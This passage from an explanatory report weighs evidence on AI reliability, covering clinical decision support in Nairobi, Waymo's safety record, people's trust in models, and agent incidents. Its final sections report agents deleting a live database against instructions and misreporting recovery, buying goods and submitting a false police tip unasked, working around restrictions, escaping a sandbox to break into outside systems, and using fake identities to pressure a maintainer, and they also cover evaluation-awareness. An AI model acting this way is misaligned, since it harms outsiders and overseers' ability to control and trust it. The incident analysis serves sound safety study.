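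The size of the improvement is uncertain for several reasons. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff took part in the analysis. Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (their agreement was 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also judged the care from the notes alone, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes. An officer who had always asked about allergies, but began to write down the answers only when a yellow light appeared, would therefore appear to be giving better care.

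Patients reported little difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose officer had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could easily explain the gap, and more than 60% of patients didn't answer.

The study is most informative about supervision. Penda ran the tool silently for officers without access to it, so that the two groups could be compared. In the first month, officers with the tool left red warnings unresolved almost as often as the tool would have shown them for the other group. Managers then began coaching officers, naming a champion in each clinic, and telling officers how they compared with colleagues. Engineers also fixed a delay that had appeared only when many officers used the tool at once, but the model stayed the same throughout. Unresolved warnings fell to 20% of visits, while the rate in the other group stayed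 at 40%. The reduction in treatment errors rose from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

Two patients died in cases that staff reported as safety concerns, and the tool had produced red warnings about both. One patient's officer was in the group without the tool, so nobody saw the warnings. The other patient died in the first month, when warnings didn't appear reliably, and it's unclear whether the officer saw them.

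### The trials of 2026

Penda's clinics then hosted a randomised trial with 103 officers and 9,691 patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose officer did not. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

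The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that the tool led to between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of the failure rate, but not a modest improvement.

Officers with the tool again wrote better diagnoses and treatment plans, according to the physicians who reviewed their notes. Patients didn't visibly benefit, which fits the suspicion that better notes account for part of the improvement. But the trial could also have missed a real benefit, because most primary care patients recover whatever the officer does. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, an officer credits the tool with helping her find an infant's heart defect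 that she would otherwise have missed. If she had sent that child home, the error might well not have shown up within 14 days.

The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, in largely the same clinics. Some officers in the comparison group had presumably used the tool for weeks and learned from it, which would shrink the difference between the groups. This time, Penda offered no extra incentives to follow the advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, yet officers followed only 20% fully and 57% partly. The reviewers thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

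Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the tool. The true rate of harm linked to the tool could still be as high as one in 1,600, according to the rule of three, because the study included only about 4,700 patients. Agweyu and colleagues say a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events.

| Randomised trial | Type of AI | Main outcome | With AI | Without AI |
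|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening (MASAI) | Narrow | Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Heart recordings | Narrow | Deaths within 90 days | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Penda's clinics | General | Treatment failures within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% |

AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, talks to patients itself but has had a much smaller test. In a study Google published in October 2026, it took medical histories from 98 real patients. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). With 98 patients, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be about 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it supports the suggestion in Schaekermann's announcement for Google, *Study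 in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026), only as an idea worth testing in a trial.

### Better transfer or better supervision?

At first sight, GPT-4o, the general model, transferred better than Epic's narrow formula. The formula became much less accurate when it moved between American hospitals. GPT-4o, adapted only with a prompt, gave mostly appropriate advice in Nairobi on a far wider range of complaints.

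But Penda tested the tool on its own patients, adjusted the thresholds for months and watched how officers used it, which Epic's customers often didn't do. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that US hospitals have commonly installed sepsis models without checking them locally. Epic's model became more accurate when hospitals retrained it on local records. The narrow system in MASAI did well with a radiologist reading every scan. Local adaptation and close supervision therefore accompany success in both narrow and general systems, so comparing Epic's first model with AI Consult can't separate their effects from that of generality.

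The outcome evidence currently favours narrow systems, which have been credited with a reduction in deaths. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) likewise finds more consistent evidence for prediction than for diagnostic reasoning. It cites a 2025 study in which AI systems handled uncertainty more like medical students than experienced doctors, and tended to commit to an answer when the case was ambiguous. However, the models in these studies, including Penda's GPT-4o, are now old. It is also easier for narrow systems to improve outcomes, because developers choose one condition where early warning is known to help.

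Penda's fixed rules greatly improved care for the conditions they covered, and its language model gave some help with everything else, which suggests that generality itself adds wider coverage. Nobody seems to have run a trial to separate the two effects. Such a trial could give one group of officers warnings from fixed rules and another group warnings from a language model, with the same lights and coaching for both.

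### Waymo's crash rates

Self-driving taxis operate without a person approving each decision, so their record comes closer to showing what a system does by itself. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the largest such record in the United States. The cars do only one job, but they meet an unlimited variety of situations.

Nobody assigns trips at random to Waymo and human drivers, so researchers have to construct the comparison:

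1. They count Waymo's crashes of a given severity, using reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator, and divide by the miles driven without a person at the wheel.
2. They calculate the human rate from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas and similar roads.
3. They adjust the human rate for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and for crashes that people don't report to the police.

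Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, applied this method to 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. Crashes with a suspected serious injury were 85% less frequent than for human drivers. There were so few of these crashes that the plausible range was wide, from 39% to 99%. In Waymo's figures for 96 million miles, up to June 2025, the reduction was 91% for serious injuries and 80% for all injuries.

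Waymo produced these figures and chose the adjustments, so critics can reasonably question them. The correction for unreported crashes matters most, since it raises the human injury rate by nearly half, but removing it would only change an 80% reduction to about 71%. The average human driver is also a low standard, because it includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. To account for the older cars, the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles with those for recent cars that had modern safety features. Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims.

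The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries where they operate is strong, but the evidence that they cause fewer deaths is much weaker. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 96 million miles would produce about one death, so the presence or absence of a single fatal crash is almost no evidence either way. The averages also can't rule out a failure in which many cars make the same mistake at once, which is possible because, unlike human drivers, the cars run the same software.

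Waymo also chooses where and when to drive. Most of the miles in these studies come from Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, which have little snow. The company prepares for each new city by mapping it and driving there with a person at the wheel. Its overall average would barely change if the first months in a small new market went badly.

### School buses and a power cut

A low crash rate does not rule out other safety problems. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. Austin's school district reported 19 occasions in autumn 2025 on which Waymo cars had passed a stopped bus, some of them after an update that was meant to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars in December, but the district continued to report violations in January 2026.

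None of these violations injured anyone, so they don't appear in the injury statistics, but in each case a child could have stepped out in front of the car. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, and nobody can tell whether Waymo's cars do so more often without a count of the times they stopped correctly. A stopped bus is not a novel situation. The repeated violations are evidence that a system can handle millions of unusual moments in traffic and still break a familiar rule, and that its developers can misjudge whether they have fixed the problem.

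On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the cars passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a queue formed, and stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

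The failure occurred because hundreds of cars became uncertain at once. The cars could handle one dark traffic light, and the safeguard worked when a single car was uncertain. A hospital that sends its AI assistant's uncertain cases to a doctor has the same weakness. If the assistant handles 1,000 cases a day and usually refers 2% of them, the doctor sees 20. If a new virus makes it uncertain about 30%, she sees 300, probably on a day when she is already busy.

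### Maps, remote help and stopping

Waymo's cars rely on three safeguards that limit how much they have to generalise. They drive only in areas the company has mapped in detail, so software can check whether a car is within its operating domain. When the software is uncertain how to proceed, the car can send a query to a remote worker or receive a suggested path, but it still does the driving. If neither is enough, the car stops, preferably at the side of the road.

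Each safeguard depends on the car detecting that it has a problem. A car that doesn't detect the bus's stop sign won't request help with it. Pulling over to stop is usually the cautious choice, but it isn't always safe. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over without detecting that she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

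These safeguards also make it hard to credit Waymo's record to the driving software alone. The injury rates depend on the software, the maps, the remote workers and the decision to suspend service in bad conditions, just as Penda's results depend on both the model and the coaching.

### General models for rare events

Maps and rules can't cover everything that happens on a road, so developers have begun to add vision-language models, which take in images and describe or reason about them in words. In December 2025 Waymo described a system that pairs a fast component, which combines data from cameras, radar and laser sensors, with a vision-language model based on Google's Gemini, which interprets unusual scenes. If a car is on fire ahead, for instance, the lane beside it may be physically clear, and the fast component could classify it as safe. The vision-language model has learned about burning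 cars from the internet and can suggest another route.

The strongest case for generality in driving is that no fleet will collect many examples of every rare event. One objection is speed, since a car at 40 miles an hour covers about 18 metres for every second a large language model spends processing the scene. Such models can also describe things that aren't there, and a car that brakes hard for an imaginary fire may cause a crash. Even a low false alarm rate matters, because ordinary scenes vastly outnumber rare ones. Suppose one mile in a million contains an emergency that only the language model would recognise, and the model falsely reports one every 100,000 miles. The car will then react to ten imaginary emergencies for every real one of this kind.

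The design can limit the damage if the language model only advises and conventional software rejects any path that would hit something. The hospital's triage assistant had a similar limit, as it could raise a patient's urgency but never lower it. Developers would still need to know how often the advice is right.

Waymo's published crash rates can't be used to measure the language model's effect on crashes, because they don't compare otherwise identical cars with and without the model. A company could partly solve this problem with a shadow mode like Penda's. It would run the model silently on every trip, record each time the model would have changed the car's path, and have people judge which path was better. This would reveal when the model reacted to fires that weren't there, without putting anyone at risk. It would be less informative about real fires, because nobody would see how other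 drivers and pedestrians would have reacted if the car had followed the model's advice.

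## Studies of the people who rely on and supervise AI

Waymo decides where its cars may drive, but most people who use a language model decide for themselves what to ask it. They can't test every kind of question first, so they try a few and guess from the answers how the model will do on the rest. The model's reliability in use therefore depends partly on how accurate those guesses are.

### How people extend what they have seen

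After seeing a model's answer to one question, people estimate how likely it is to get a second question right. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the way people do this the human generalisation function in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*

The researchers asked people online to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimates. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. The survey produced 18,972 such judgements.

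In a pilot, most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change them, and retrained it as the survey went on. On 492 new pairs, BERT's discrimination was 0.81. A simpler program, given only whether the AI system's earlier answer was right, scored 0.60, so people's guesses follow patterns that depend on what the questions are about.

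According to BERT's predictions, people revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. They also seem to consider difficulty, so they expect a model that fails an easy question to fail a hard one, but success on the easy question does little to change their expectations for the hard one.

It is sensible to expect a person who answers one question correctly to answer a related, easier one, but the same inference can mislead people about a language model. Llama 2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but couldn't tell which of two acts was clearly wrong. In both cases, people who saw the right answer had become more confident that the model would get the other question right.

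### A better model with worse results

Vafa and colleagues prove that improving a model can lower its success rate in use. Suppose one model correctly answers every question that another does, and neither is always right or always wrong. Then some choice of questions for each model gives the weaker one the higher success rate.

Suppose a nurse has 200 questions a month: 100 about dose conversions, 60 about interactions between common drugs, and 40 about interactions between rare ones. Her old AI assistant gets only the conversions right. She soon notices, so she uses the assistant only for conversions and looks up everything else.

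A new assistant gets all the conversions and common interactions right, but only half of the rare interactions. She tries a few common interactions, sees that the answers are correct, and begins to use it for everything. Each month she gets 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong one loses nine, and looking something up gains nothing. She gained 100 points a month with the old assistant, and with the new one she gains 180 − 180 = 0. She would have gained 160 if she had kept looking up the rare interactions.

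To test whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared the results of eight models with the confidence that BERT predicted people would have. Their score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. Giving more weight to wrong answers represents a more cautious user, who needs more confidence before relying on a model.

| Model | User needs 50% confidence | 90% | 99% |
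|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at 50% and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, so more capable models may do worse where errors have serious consequences.

The evidence for this is weak. At 99%, the best and worst models' scores differ by only 0.013, on a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The score at that level is almost entirely people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. GPT-4 gets fewer questions wrong, but that doesn't raise its score. A user could therefore receive fewer wrong answers from GPT-4 than from Alpaca, despite GPT-4's lower score.

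More notably, the predicted confidence in wrong answers was similar for all eight models, at a little over 60%. But the models are old, and BERT predicted the confidence of someone who had seen a single answer. A nurse who has used an assistant for months may judge its answers better.

### Consultants at the jagged frontier

In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to test what happens when professionals use a model on tasks it does badly. They described it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The frontier is the boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks it does badly. They call it jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides. The study appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026).

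The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it. One set of 18 tasks, about developing and launching a new shoe, was within GPT-4's capabilities. Consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more of these tasks than those without AI, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. Those who had scored lowest beforehand gained the most.

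The researchers designed the other task, a business case, so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants had to say which of a company's brands had the most potential, and the right answer depended on combining a spreadsheet with details in interview notes. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also had the introduction. Graders still rated the recommendations of consultants with GPT-4 more highly, even when the answer was wrong, so a manager reading them would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

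Because the researchers chose a case that GPT-4 would fail, the result doesn't show how often such tasks come up in a consultant's work. The gains were mostly in speed and polish and the losses in correctness, so we can't subtract one from the other. Today's models would probably solve that case, but each new model changes which tasks AI can handle, and its users then have to find the limits again.

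### The public and medical chatbots

Many people who ask a chatbot about their health lack the expertise that the consultants had in their field. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine.

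| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people who didn't, and were less likely to name a relevant condition. The models' medical knowledge did not measurably help these users.

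In the conversations, users often left out important symptoms because they didn't know which ones mattered. The models' replies usually included a relevant condition at some point, but they also included wrong ones, and users often failed to pick out the relevant one. Advice could also depend on small differences in wording. When two people described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

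Penda's clinics got better results with one of the same models, GPT-4o. Trained officers there wrote the notes and judged the advice, which may explain much of the difference.

Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, so a developer who tested only with simulated users would have missed most of the problem. The study used models from 2024, and its participants were acting out scenarios, whereas someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully. A chatbot that asked more questions before answering could recover some of the missing symptoms, but testing that would again require real people.

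### Why good automation is hard to supervise

Organisations often respond to such errors by having an expert supervise the system. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this is difficult. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, including most emergencies.

An operator who only watches a plant gradually loses the skill of running it. She usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. She also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was behaving, but a supervisor in an emergency may have to act at once.

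Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Having the operator keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

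The operator may also be unable to tell whether the computer is right, particularly if the company installed it because it makes better decisions than she does. A control system can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until nobody can correct the fault. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but language models' failures are often not obvious.

Bainbridge's remedies included having operators take manual control for a short period in every shift and practise on simulators. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general strategies. Operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they get so little practice on the job.

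Better automation can be safer overall even when people catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an assistant makes an error in 5% of discharge letters, and a nurse who sees errors every day catches 80% of them. One letter in 100 then goes out with an error. A newer assistant makes errors in only 0.1% of letters, and the nurse, who now rarely sees one, catches 20%. Fewer than one letter in 1,000 then goes out with an error.

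A change in conditions can leave patients worse off than they were with the old assistant. If a new records system pushes the error rate back up to 5% and the nurse still catches only 20% of errors, four letters in 100 will go out with an error until one of those rates improves.

### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Bainbridge's argument drew on studies of industrial operators. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar loss of skill among doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. After that, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the software was on.

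One study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of medical AI reducing doctors' unaided performance.

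Something other than AI may explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no record of how long each examination took. The fall was largest at the two centres with the highest rates beforehand, so it could partly be a return to normal after a period of unusually high rates. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

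The results with AI add to the doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, as many trials indicate, the later patients may have had fewer of them. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that those trials overstated the benefit because doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at working without AI.

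A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
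|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped only the less experienced doctors. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did clearly better or worse afterwards than before. A moderate loss remains possible, since the range for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points. Less experienced doctors were also still learning during the trial, which could hide some loss.

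Both studies may be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might disappear once the software is gone. In that case, the Polish doctors may have been less attentive without the software rather than less able. Doctors at a hospital whose software fails for a day would be in the same position as the Polish doctors, because they are used to its help.

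### How developers restrict their agents

Companies that run AI agents have mostly tried to avoid depending on a supervisor's ability to take over a long task. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed developers of 86 agents that were in use or on trial with real users. Reliability was the developers' main difficulty, and they dealt with it largely by limiting what the agents could do:

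- **Short runs.** 68% of the agents took at most 10 steps before a person stepped in.
- **Fixed sequences.** In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, developers had laid out the order of the work. One agent that handles insurance approvals always checks coverage, then medical necessity, then risks.
- **Limited powers.** Some agents can read a company's systems but not change them. Others work in an isolated copy, where conventional software checks the result before it takes effect.
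- **Human checks.** 74% of the developers who answered the question relied on people to judge the output.

Errors have less chance to accumulate in short runs. In the earlier example of an agent with a 99% chance of success per step, cutting the task from 50 steps to 10 would raise its success rate from about 60% to about 90%. A person who checks every 10 steps also has less to read and a better idea of what the agent has been doing, which partly addresses Bainbridge's concern about people having to take over.

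Several teams have a language model score each answer, then send the low-scoring ones to an expert along with a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample is their only way to find wrong answers that the model scored highly. Some teams keep old models running because a newer one would break software and instructions written for the old one. A more capable model can therefore make a working system less reliable, at least until somebody adapts the software and instructions to it.

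Pan and colleagues conclude that developers achieve reliability through the design of the whole system. The survey shows that developers believe this, but the researchers didn't measure how often the agents failed. They also studied only systems that had reached users, so they can't tell whether abandoned projects used the same restrictions. Many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks. The answers date from 2025, and developers may since have given newer agents more freedom.

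### What users say about unreliability

In December 2025, Anthropic invited users of its Claude chatbot to be interviewed by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3%. People could raise several concerns, and for many of them unreliability wasn't the main one.

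Anthropic also counted how many people discussed AI's effect on decisions anywhere in the interview. Unreliability came up in 37% of interviews and better decisions in 22%. Of the people who discussed unreliability, 79% had experienced it themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced unreliability, but they were also the most likely to report that AI had improved their decisions. They may keep using a tool that makes mistakes because they can check its work.

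The ranking of concerns depends on who answers and how. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans at about the same time as the interviews with Claude users. The most common fear in the survey was job loss, at 64%, followed by dependence on AI for thinking, at 56%. The Claude users had already found AI useful enough to keep using, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their worries. Claude also sorted their answers into categories.

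Neither survey can show how often AI systems fail, because nobody counted the answers that were right. People in one profession might report more errors than people in another because they use AI more, give it harder work or check it more carefully. If complaints rise from one year to the next, the models may have become worse, or people may have begun to use them for more important tasks.

Surveys also miss the errors that users don't notice. Suppose a nurse checks 100 discharge letters from each of two AI assistants. The first assistant makes 10 obvious errors, and she corrects them all. The second makes five plausible errors, and she notices only one, so the other four reach patients. In a survey, she would report 10 errors from the first assistant and one from the second. To find the four she missed, the hospital would need a pharmacist to recheck letters she had already approved.

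## Incident reports

Incident reports are a poor guide to how often AI systems fail, because the public mostly learns of a failure when somebody happens to notice it and publishes it. They are much more useful for showing how a failure unfolds, including whether the system failed to adapt to its situation or adapted in a way nobody wanted. More capable models should have fewer failures of the first kind, but they may also find more unwanted ways to adapt.

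### Wrong laws and a deleted database

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions, drawing on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. The Markup, a news organisation, tested it the following March. The chatbot told landlords that they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and shops that they could refuse cash. Both are illegal in New York but legal in much of the United States. The chatbot may have answered with what is true in most places, as GPT-4o did when it treated an oxygen level that is ordinary in Nairobi as abnormal.

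Rabanser and colleagues cite several incidents, including one in July 2025 in which the AI assistant of Replit, a programming platform, deleted a user's live database. The user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, had told the assistant to change nothing without his permission. The assistant then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. The situation required very little adaptation, because the instruction was explicit and following it meant leaving the database alone.

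When Lemkin asked why it had happened, the assistant wrote that it had panicked. A language model's explanation of its earlier actions is also generated text, so it's weak evidence of the cause. In response, Replit separated the databases developers experiment on from live ones. That protects users even if the assistant ignores its instructions again, which matters because the newest models still broke some rules in Rabanser and colleagues' repeated runs.

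A *Washington Post* columnist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, without asking him to confirm the purchase. Operator coped well with an unfamiliar shop but failed by doing more than the columnist wanted.

### A false murder tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude: exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data, and getting around limits on one of its own tools. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access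 for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and asked witnesses to come forward. On 18 July, the model submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police form, saying that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't contain one.

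The model's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions". Whether a false tip counts as destructive is debatable, but a person with the same instructions would almost certainly have recognised that inventing a witness statement was wrong. The main failure was therefore poor judgement in a case the rules didn't cover. Clearer rules would have helped only if someone had thought of police tip forms, or of forms in general.

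The notification of the tip went to the police department's spam folder. Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

### Agents that attacked outsiders

Some agents more skilled than Haiku 4.5 have done worse things. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

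The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month, during a security exercise in which seven models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

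Nobody had told the Mythos 5 agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that it did so because it kept looking for ways to complete a difficult task. Trying another approach when the first one fails is useful for most work, but here the agent did so without respecting the limits of the exercise.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters that normally block misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise without exceeding its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because that hadn't seemed necessary with models trained to behave well.

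### Replaying the attack

One incident can't show which of these conditions caused it, so AISI reran parts of it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the point just before the agent submitted the malicious code. During long tasks, the agent relies on a summary of its earlier work. They added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, then let the agent continue with simulated tools and no internet access.

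When the researchers asked Mythos 5 separately after about four such edits, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it continued the attack in every run, even after 16 edits. Adding a section with instructions not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

An explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than a statement of the facts that made it necessary. This is some support for firm rules, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 12% of runs. With only 25 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 31%. The researchers put the prohibition in the summary, and a model might follow it more reliably if it were in the system instructions.

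Mythos 5 often justified the attack by stating that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting that conclusion. Less capable Anthropic models used such arguments less often, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that the model reasoned towards whatever would let it finish the task. They also suggest that its safety training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Earlier experiments found a similar gap between chat and agentic tasks, and showed that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to other misconduct. But AISI couldn't test this explanation because it lacked the necessary information about Anthropic's training.

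Anthropic had already changed its mind about three similar incidents. In July it disclosed that Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests, and said the models seemed to believe the targets were simulated. In September, after rerunning parts of the tests, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

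One of those models stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the target was real, but it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points. A single run can therefore be misleading about a model's judgement, whether the run ends well or badly.

### Other models in similar situations

AISI also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the problem was specific to one exercise. In each, the model had a legitimate security task but could try to attack an outsider to complete it. The table shows how often each model attempted the final step of such an attack, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it didn't.

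| Model | Attempted the final step | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

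GPT-5.5 never attempted the final step, apparently because it couldn't find a practical way to do it. If that is right, a more skilled model with the same attitude would have attacked more often. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then to GPT-6 Astra. This is the clearest sign in these reports that greater adaptability can make a system less safe.

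By contrast, Anthropic's later models, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, almost never attacked. Either their training taught them to respect limits, or they recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that someone might be testing its alignment (whether it acts as people intend), while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because the model correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated.

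Tests can also make models look worse than they are in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted the rate substantially in the other. A security exercise that appears to reward breaking in by any means may therefore lead a model to attack more readily than it would in real work. Nobody yet knows whether this bias or the opposite one is larger in AISI's scenarios.

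### Obstacles that agents don't mention

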